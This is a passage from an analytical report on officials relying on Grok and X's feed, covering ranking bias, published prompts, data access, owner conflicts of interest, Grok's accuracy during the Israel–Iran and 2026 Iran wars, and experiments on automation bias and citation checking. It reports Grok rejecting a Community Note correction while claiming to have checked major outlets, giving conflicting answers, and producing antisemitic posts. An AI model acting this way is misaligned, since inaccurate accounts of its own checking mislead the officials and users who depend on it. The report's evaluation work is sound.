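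Followers gained this way could also affect an assistant's answers. Schuster and colleagues found that language models tend to favour accounts with more followers, so a temporary ranking change might affect answers even after the company has reversed it, though no one has tested this.

The trial has several weaknesses. About 15% of participants admitted they had not used their assigned feed most of the time. People who chose the chronological feed before the trial may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. The company could also have changed the ranking during the trial without the researchers knowing. The results are from 2023 and concern the home feed, whereas Grok uses search.

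Later work suggests that the general pattern has lasted, though its size varies. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 14% more political content and 39% more toxic content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Some effects differed sharply between left- and right-leaning users. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of the months. A seven-week trial could therefore miss considerable variation.

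None of this shows that Musk ordered a conservative tilt. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), published a year before Musk bought the company, reported a Twitter experiment that kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed for comparison. It found that ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A system that promotes whatever gets the most engagement could produce this tilt under any owner.

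### Engagement with Musk's own account

The evidence that X's ranking has favoured Musk himself is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared his account with those of other prominent political figures from January to October 2024. They found a jump in engagement around 13 July, the day Trump survived an assassination attempt and Musk endorsed him.

| | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
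| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views per post | +138% | +57% | 52% more |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 34% more |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% more |

The last column divides one growth factor by the other, for example 2.38/1.57 for views. A general surge of interest in politics should have raised every account's numbers, so the comparison accounts serve the same purpose as a second feed in the ministry example.

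Graham and Andrejevic can't rule out causes specific to Musk. He was very famous and had just entered a presidential campaign, so people would have paid him more attention even if X had changed nothing. They acknowledge that outsiders can't be sure about the cause and that X's restrictions limited their data. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* called the findings preliminary. X didn't answer a request for comment.

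The suspicion is worth taking seriously partly because Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts in February 2023, after one about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar post by President Biden. He then posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter", which Graham and Andrejevic read as apparent confirmation. If the reports are right, the company can promote a single account and has done so, but this doesn't show that it did so in July 2024.

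### The same problem at TikTok

Researchers have found a political skew on TikTok, but they, too, have been unable to identify its cause. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 test accounts over 27 weeks for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then whatever TikTok recommended.

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The difference was largest for attacks on the other side. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan recommendations to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those to Republican accounts.

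Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended based only on likes, views and similar measures. The real skew was substantially larger than the models predicted, but they could not tell whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the unique videos recommended.

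TikTok's owner at the time was ByteDance, a Chinese company. President Biden had just signed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, so the company had an obvious interest in the election, but the data don't support any conclusion about motive. In January 2026, a joint venture in which ByteDance kept only a minority stake took over the US business. An agency that had learned to correct for TikTok's skew would then have had to measure it again.

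### What outsiders can check in published prompts and code

xAI and X have answered some of the criticism by publishing material. The prompts are useful. Anyone can read them and look for a line like the one from February, and researchers can run old versions to compare the answers, as the Times did.

But the published prompts may be incomplete. After the Hitler posts, xAI blamed instructions that included "You tell it like it is". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this text was missing from the prompt history the company had published. Old code, which Lim said was responsible, could explain the gap. Even so, someone who had read every published prompt on 7 July would have had no warning. xAI was publishing its prompts by hand, so Willison recommended that it publish them automatically whenever it put them into use.

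X first published ranking code in March 2023, which made its ranking publicly auditable, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). It released a new version on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised further releases every four weeks with notes explaining the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). That schedule called for four updates by mid-May. On 15 May, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) counted only two recorded sets of changes, although the company may have merged earlier ones.

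The May release came with a small demonstration model instead of the one X runs. X's ranking relies on a trained model that predicts how users will react to each post. Published code could expose a crude rule, such as a line that boosts one named account, but a preference for activists over newspapers could come from the model's learned numbers, with no line of code that mentions either. Outsiders also can't confirm that X's servers run the published version. In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers told Engadget that the January release wasn't much use for understanding how X works.

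The alternative is to measure what the platform shows people, as Gauthier and colleagues did. This requires access to the platform's posts but not to the company's code.

### Losing access

The owner also decides who may search the feed. In 2016, The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had stopped Dataminr, a company that scanned all public tweets for signs of breaking news, from selling its alerts to US intelligence agencies. Twitter, which owned a small stake in Dataminr, cited a long-standing policy against the sale of its data for surveillance. Other customers kept the service. Intelligence analysts lost a source because a private company disapproved of one use of it, and a government might reasonably depend less on a feed for that reason alone. The platform has since changed owners and is now a selling point for a product used inside the Pentagon.

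In February 2023 Twitter announced, with a week's notice, that it would end free access for software that reads or writes posts. It later extended the deadline and introduced paid plans. The change affected organizations that supply information as well as people who study it. New York's transport authority stopped posting service alerts in April because it didn't want to pay, and Twitter restored free access for public alerts in May. During the gap, an assistant that relied on Twitter would have found fewer official reports of a closed subway line and could have treated the lack of alerts as a sign of normal service.

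The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to let qualified researchers study public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act. In one, X's terms barred these researchers from collecting public posts themselves, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two concerned its blue checks and its archive of adverts. Musk rejected the decision. SQ Magazine's *X open sources feed algorithm* (2026) noted that X released its ranking code after this fine, but the code does not replace access to the posts.

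An agency's loss is partly indirect. Independent researchers might notice a slow change in ranking that the agency's staff would miss, but only while those researchers can afford enough data.

### When the owner has an interest in the answer

The owner of X is also a government contractor, a regulated business and a frequent subject of posts on the platform. SpaceX launches military satellites, sells internet access through Starlink and needs government licenses for its rockets. Safety regulators oversee Tesla, Musk's car company. An official at an agency that hires or regulates these companies might ask Grok about a competitor's rocket or complaints about a car's brakes.

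In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned xAI's $200 million Pentagon contract because Musk had recently worked in government with access to sensitive contracting data. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) quotes a former contracting official who said the award "came out of nowhere". This doesn't prove that Musk influenced the award.

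The other part concerns information that officials give the company. In a February 2026 letter, Jon Ossoff and five other senators asked whether X or any third party could see the Pentagon's prompts, outputs and logs, and how the department would keep them from SpaceX (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Questions about a rival's satellites, for example, could reveal what the department plans to buy. The letter doesn't allege that SpaceX has seen any such questions.

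A 2025 executive order addresses some of this by requiring the AI systems that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025) argues that Grok fails this test, and cites Senate testimony in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that its antisemitic answers weren't truth-seeking. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that was campaigning against the government's purchase of Grok. Even a neutral model could give a slanted answer if the feed left out relevant posts, and testing the model alone would not catch that.

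An official can allow for a conflict of interest without assuming that anyone has acted on it. Suppose a new Starlink terminal has a 50% chance of having a serious fault and that, if it does, a search of X would find complaints 95% of the time. If the search finds none, the chance of a fault drops to about 5%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the feed or the assistant would hide such complaints, for whatever reason. Finding no complaints would then lower the chance of a fault only to about 13%.

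The official might think it much less likely that posts about the depot fire were hidden, since Musk has no obvious stake in it. The ranking's usual bias would still apply, as would any instruction about which sources to trust.

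## How accurate feed-based answers have been in wars and breaking news

The best evidence of how often posts mislead an assistant about real events comes from Grok's answers during wars, since laboratory attacks show only how posts can mislead one. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the public @grok account, which replies when somebody tags it under a post, typically to ask "is this true?". People who tag Grok have usually picked out a post they doubt, whereas an official is more likely to ask what happened at a port overnight. Grok's error rate on tagged posts may therefore be higher than on an official's everyday questions. No public test covers the government edition.

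### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Grok began answering in X's threads in March 2025. Two months later, people who asked chatbots to check claims about India's four-day conflict with Pakistan got more falsehoods in reply, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025).

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), contains the first detailed numbers from a war. The lab used a monitoring tool to count about 450,000 posts by Grok from 12 to 15 June 2025, then used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation or checking claims. The researchers didn't grade all 130,000, so there is no overall error rate. Their accuracy figures come from a few viral posts.

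An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, got 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a correction appeared under the post, 31% of the replies accepted that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv, and another 3% placed the damage at some other airport. Grok sometimes reversed its answer within the same minute, which an official who asked only once would not see. If the answers varied independently, two people who asked before the correction would have got conflicting answers about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66).

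After the correction appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although a few replies still called the video real.

Grok handled another viral claim much better. A post said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. Its author had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

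### What agreement with Community Notes shows

The correction under the airport video was a Community Note. In this programme, volunteers write short notes on posts and mark each post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The scoring model treats each rating roughly as

rating ≈ *μ* + *g* + *h* + *r* × *s*.

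Here *μ* is the average rating, *g* is how generous this rater usually is, and *h* is the note's helpfulness. The terms *r* and *s* place the rater and the note on a scale that in practice runs from the political left to the political right. If only one side likes a note, *r* × *s* accounts for its good ratings and *h* stays low. Most notes never appear, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Community Notes are also much slower than Grok. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 about 69,157 posts. Only 4.9% of those posts received a note, displayed or not. When X did display a note, users had asked Grok first in 85.7% of cases. Grok's typical reply took under three minutes and got 44 views. The study did not measure whether the replies were right.

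In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) randomly sampled 10% of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 requests. They excluded deleted posts, and also replies, which rarely get notes, leaving 29,294 posts. Of these, 84.4% had no note of any kind and 3.3% had a note on display. Among 4,530 posts about war and geopolitics, 3.0% had a note on display. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request.

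Among the posts Grok responded to, it rated 40% true, 38% false and 20% mixed, and declined to judge 2%. It named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers, referred to unnamed reports or searches in 59.8%, and gave no evidence in 9.8%. The evidence percentages are approximate because a language model classified the answers and people checked only how it classified the verdicts. Still, an official who received such answers could trace fewer than a third of them to a source.

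In a rough comparison based on the study's figures, Grok agreed with the crowd's displayed notes about 81% of the time. About 800 posts had both a displayed note and a true or false verdict from Grok, which called about 650 of them false, in line with the note, and 152 true. Grok was rarely copying the notes, because only 5.7% of displayed notes were up before the first request. Some of the disagreements were also mild, since more than a third of the notes on the 152 posts objected to something like framing or missing context rather than the central claim.

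The 81% agreement rate is a limited measure of Grok's accuracy because X never displays notes that call a post accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts. A chatbot that called every post false would agree with the displayed notes 100% of the time. Comparing Grok's answers with those notes can show when it accepted a fake as real, but not when it dismissed a genuine video as fake.

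As a second check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web, judge a sample of 600 requests. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" answers and 80% of its "false" ones. This check can catch both false claims that Grok called true and true claims that it called false, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

### AI-written notes

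The most encouraging field result comes from a system that used Grok only for research. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes 1,614 Community Notes that the system published between November 2025 and January 2026. A Grok model gathered evidence from the web and X, and an OpenAI model decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 written by humans.

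Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, which averaged roughly 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes collected fewer ratings because the software could start only after enough users had flagged a post. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher.

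A helpful note isn't necessarily true, and the AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The system wrote nothing about 36% of the posts it retrieved, either because they didn't seem misleading or because it had too little evidence. Although it searched X, only 4.2% of its notes cited X, compared with 18.7% of human notes. It cited Reuters far more often than the volunteers did.

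### The 2026 Iran war

Mentions of Grok on X rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, according to RTÉ. RTÉ documented individual mistakes and did not take a sample, so its cases are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

In one case, a genuine video showed drainage canals along a Tehran boulevard set on fire by Israeli strikes, but Grok identified it as footage of a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users sent it footage of the wildfire for comparison, and X's head of product told it to revise its answer in line with a Community Note. Grok replied that it had checked BBC, Al Jazeera and AP footage of the Tehran strikes, and repeated that the clip came from Los Angeles.

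It had done something similar in 2025 with photographs of hungry children in Gaza, which it said were from Syria and Yemen. People then publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing one of them, although the photograph was authentic.

Grok gave conflicting answers about the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It told one user that footage of the aftermath came from a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul. In other replies it confirmed that images were from Minab and cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker that had traced key footage to the school. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counted 560 Grok replies in 17 languages that mentioned Factnameh by the ceasefire on 8 April. In some of them Grok used Factnameh's work to expose AI-generated images. The count includes only replies that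 named Factnameh, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, strongly advises against trusting Grok on any single fast-moving story or piece of conflict imagery, while adding that research suggests it may be right more often than wrong overall. These views are compatible, but an official usually needs one particular answer to be right, and a good average is of limited use for that.

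### Grok and other assistants on the same questions

The evidence is mixed on whether assistants that search the open web do clearly better than Grok on the same questions, as they should if X's feed were the main cause of Grok's errors.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok with Perplexity on X, where users could tag either one. On posts that both had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and one rated the post true and the other false 13.6% of the time. On 100 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, a difference far too small to mean anything with so few posts. The professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so Grok's 54.5% doesn't mean that it was wrong about nearly half the posts. In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed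 with the professionals 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got a result much less favourable to Grok. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 of them from before publication. Some entries cover several models:

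| Model | Entries with an error, out of 33 | Of these, about pictures or video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 23 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 |

Grok made about twice as many errors as the next worst model. Full Fact did not say which search tools each model used or how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate error rates. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website debunked the same claims when it retested them.

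Several models improved after Full Fact published. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected its answer, and Grok stopped describing a fake image of burning ambulances as real. But Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. It also stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

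Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a larger test, from May 2026, with 3,136 questions and 12,542 answers. Factual errors appeared in 43% of Grok's answers, 41% of Claude's, 25% of Gemini's and 9% of ChatGPT's. AI judges scored the answers and agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time. Claude's error rate was almost as high as Grok's even though Claude has no special link to X, so a system can have a high error rate without X's feed. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate but cited foreign state-controlled media in 51% of its answers on foreign policy, compared with 44% for Grok.

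The largest broadcaster study, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), did not include Grok. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. Searching the open web doesn't prevent errors, but the 20% can't be compared with Grok's figures because the Grok studies used different questions.

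These products also change quickly. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots, including Grok, repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. A year later, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested popular chatbots on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines. The two tests differ too much to measure progress, but a result from 2025 is a poor guide to a model on sale now.

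### Where the errors came from

An assistant can be wrong because it misreads a picture, because nobody has yet published the answer, because the model reasons badly from good evidence, or because the feed supplied something false. The documented cases sort roughly like this:

| Error | Likeliest origin |
| --- | --- |
| Grok read "Beirut Airport" in the fake airport video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic | Reading the picture |
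| It accepted an AI video of collapsing buildings because CBS News, CNN and Newsweek had reported strikes | Missing information: the reports were sound but didn't cover the video |
| It insisted that the burning canals were in Los Angeles | The model, which had the correction and rejected it |
| It said Iran had no effective navy or air force left, when public reports called them degraded | The model |
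| It placed a fire in Glasgow in Tel Aviv | Perhaps the feed, because the post's caption was false. But ChatGPT placed it in Tel Aviv too |
| It placed the Minab footage in Kabul | Perhaps the feed, because some X users were claiming the strike had never happened |

The feed is a plausible cause in only two of these cases, and nobody has published the retrieved material for either. All these cases are also ones that somebody found striking, so their proportions don't show how common each cause is. In Full Fact's list, 27 of the 33 entries concerned pictures or video, which suggests that weak visual checking explains many of them, though false captions may also have contributed.

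The feed's role is even harder to judge when a user tags Grok under a doubtful post, because the post is part of the question and Grok reads its caption whatever the search returns. An official who asks an open question doesn't give the assistant a false claim in this way, but the search could still return one.

Missing information is the easiest cause to demonstrate, since answers improved when a note or a fact-check appeared. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes research which found that volunteers wrote fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Grok may be discouraging volunteers from writing some of the corrections it relies on.

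*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much the source material matters. The researchers asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, had rated more than 6,000 political claims. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives each of the six possible ratings equal weight. Web search helped only moderately. When the researchers instead supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the models' average score more than tripled.

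So the text a model is given can greatly affect its accuracy. But those summaries nearly contained the answers, and Grok was not among the models tested. The claims also spanned 18 years, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that models could do worse on breaking news.

### An experiment that swaps the feed

Most of these studies cannot isolate the feed's effect, because Grok also differs from its rivals in its training, instructions and search tools. Renault and colleagues also found differences between versions of Grok, with those for developers agreeing with fact-checkers more than the account on X did.

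Isolating the feed would take one model, the same questions and different feeds. With X Search and Web Search as separate tools, an agency could already run the test on the commercial version of Grok. It would need four set-ups:

- no search;
- X only;
- the open web only, with X's own pages blocked;
- X and the open web together.

All four set-ups would have to use the same model version, instructions and amount of retrieved text. They would get each question at the same times, perhaps one hour, six hours and a day after an event. Each would answer several times, since Grok's searches vary. About half of the claims should turn out to be true, so that a model can't score well by doubting everything. Some questions should have no answer yet, and the right response to those is to say so. Weeks later, graders would mark the answers against the established facts without knowing which set-up produced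 each one.

The agency should also save every set of posts the system retrieves. It could then trace a wrong answer from the X-only version to a false post that the model treated as true, a good post that it did not use, or a search that found nothing useful. Giving the saved posts to a different model would show how much of the problem is specific to Grok.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose that on 20% of questions the X-only version is right and the web-only version wrong, or the reverse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need about

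(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 630 questions.

With 100 questions, a test could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points. Answers to questions about the same event tend to be wrong together, so the 630 questions should cover many events. Cost is not an obstacle, since at 44 posts per question and $5 per thousand posts, one pass through the questions would cost about $140 for the posts, plus the charge for the text the model reads and writes.

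The agency should report the results by hour and by type of question, because a single average would hide both the strengths and the weaknesses of the X-only version. An hour after an explosion in a small town, for example, that version might be the only one that has any information about it, but also the most likely to misidentify who was responsible.

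## How officials treat the answer

An official who gets a wrong answer about an explosion can still avoid acting on it by noticing how thin the evidence is. This is harder when an assistant has condensed dozens of posts into one paragraph, because the summary usually leaves out the details that would reveal how thin the evidence is.

### What the paragraph leaves out

Suppose an official asks about the fuel depot fire and the search returns 44 posts. In the first, from 02:14, harbourlight_77 shares the clip and blames a drone. Forty accounts repeat the clip and add nothing. Two people say a pump exploded, and one of them has a cousin who works at the depot. The last post is footage of an older fire. The assistant writes:

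> A drone struck a fuel depot near the port's north quay at about 02:14, setting it on fire, according to multiple posts and video on X. A few users have suggested that the fire was accidental.

Six working links follow.

| | In the 44 posts | In the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources for the drone | One person and 40 copies | "Multiple posts and video" |
| Grade for the drone claim | F3 at best | None |
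| Disagreement | Two people blame a pump, one with a possible link to the depot | "A few users" |
| Time | 02:14 is when the clip went up | 02:14 is when the drone struck |
| What the search did not find | A drone in the clip, or any post from the fire service or the depot | Nothing about this |

With the earlier figures, an official who started at 10% and counted one source for the drone would now be at 18%. If the same official took "multiple posts" to mean five independent sources, they would be at 78%.

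Lack of space isn't the reason for the loss. This version is one word longer:

> One new, anonymous account says a drone hit the depot. Forty accounts repost its clip, which shows a fire but no drone. Two accounts blame a pump. The search found nothing from the fire service or the depot.

Smooth writing can also make people too confident. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them thought it was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

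### Experiments with wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting tested only members of the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then got advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

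People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. But changing an answer was often right, so these percentages measure how often people deferred to the AI, not how often it misled them.

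Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public sample. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8% and 18% for trials with wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

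That is encouraging, though the cadets are students, not serving officers. Their training may explain the difference, but AI also became much more familiar between 2022, when the public took the test, and 2025, when the cadets did.

Neither experiment used a language model, which can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The participants in at least the first two of the paper's four experiments were psychology undergraduates.

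| | Assistant always right | Assistant always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded 67% of the time | Persuaded 21% of the time |
| People got no feedback | Persuaded 38% of the time | Persuaded 48% of the time |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong. Even with feedback, they were not fully protected. In the first experiment, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on the last question, which they had been unsure about. An official who asks about a distant skirmish may wait weeks for the facts, or never get them, and so is more like the participants who got no feedback.

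The most relevant trial with working professionals tested caseworkers at nonprofit organisations, who do similar work to some civil servants but aren't government officials. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 of them in Los Angeles 45 questions about food-stamp rules. Some saw no suggestions, while the others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had written in advance to be right or wrong. On the 35 questions that ever came with a wrong suggestion, the caseworkers' accuracy was:

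| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Overall, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, with the largest drop on questions that most caseworkers could have answered alone. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so a chatbot would have to be right roughly 81% of the time to avoid reducing average accuracy. On hard questions, that threshold is about 17%. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them.

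The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it was in fact was 0.04, practically zero.

Studies of military and government officials mostly don't measure whether staff act on an AI assistant's mistakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts on spotting fake pictures. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a trial in which central bank staff used AI for work with documents or data. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about when they would trust AI in strategic decisions. None of the three tested how officials respond to mistakes in an assistant's summary of posts.

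### Whether people open the links

An official could recover much of the lost information by opening the links, but the available experiments suggest that few would. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 online participants ask a chatbot anything they liked, and attached zero, one or five citations to its answers. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once.

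Ding and colleagues gave some participants random links from other people's questions, and these earned less trust than relevant links. Li and Aral (2025) found no such difference in a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed Google's AI answers to 4,927 American adults, and links increased trust equally whether or not they were valid. The random links in the smaller study may have been easier to spot, since hovering over one showed an address that often had nothing to do with the question.

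In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, including Grok 3. The students rarely opened the references, even though they had been asked to judge accuracy. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students clicked on only about 12% of them. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for other people, but the result agrees with the larger study by Ding and colleagues.

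The effort of checking probably matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Opening six posts, finding the first upload and looking for a drone in a 14-second clip is considerably more work than reading two sentences.

For the depot fire, an official who did open one of the six links would probably find a copy of the clip. The link would work and the post would mention a drone, so the answer would seem to pass the check. To see the problem, the official would have to notice that the clip shows no drone, or open several links and see that they all lead to the same video.

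### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Li and Aral also coloured parts of some answers to show how confident the AI was. Participants trusted these answers less and were less willing to share them, even when the colours marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. Participants made no decisions based on the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the colours would have improved their judgment or only made them warier of everything.

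A general warning may do little. Jones and colleagues told participants that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but this wasn't enough to stop the assistant that was always wrong from persuading many of them. Everyone got the warning, so its effect is unknown.

The cadets provide the best evidence that a specific statement can change decisions. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For comparable members of the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A label such as F3 might therefore help an official who has learned what it means, although even trained officers have read the Admiralty grades inconsistently.

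### Ignoring good advice

People also reject AI advice that is right. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew disregarded correct output from the ship's combat system.

In the caseworker trial, people whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time answered only 76% of questions correctly on average. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, so they would have done much better by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". An official who has read about Grok's worst mistakes might similarly dismiss an accurate early report of an attack.

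Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, and the public in 45%, but these figures probably overstate distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had no reason to change their answers.

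Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people distrust it in general. Horowitz and Kahn found that trust in AI tended to rise with background in it, and in Li and Aral's experiment frequent users trusted AI answers more than other people did. But people can think well of AI without deferring to a particular piece of advice, and those with the most background changed their answers least often. Participants with perfect practice scores also followed AI advice less often than those who got every practice round wrong. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey in which American officers questioned the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. But what officers say in a survey may differ from what they do when they are tired and AI gives them a plausible answer.

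Removing the AI assistant wouldn't solve the problem, because people also trust human sources too much. When Horowitz and Kahn presented the adviser as a well-trained human analyst, participants, again from the general public, changed their answers about 24% of the time, regardless of how well they had done during practice. Professional analysts relied on Curveball without any help from AI. Jones and colleagues did find more trust in AI when they compared AI and human advisers directly. Participants followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65%.

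### When an official's action becomes new evidence

Suppose the port authority reads the assistant's answer and closes the road as a precaution. It posts: "North quay road closed after reported drone strike." The next search returns that post, and a government body now appears to confirm the story.

Suppose a port authority's post reporting a drone strike would normally be 20 times as likely after a real strike as without one. An official who thinks a strike is 18% likely and counts the post as new evidence would raise that estimate to about 81%. The estimate should stay at 18%, because the port authority had read the AI's answer and would have posted the same words whether or not there had been a drone.

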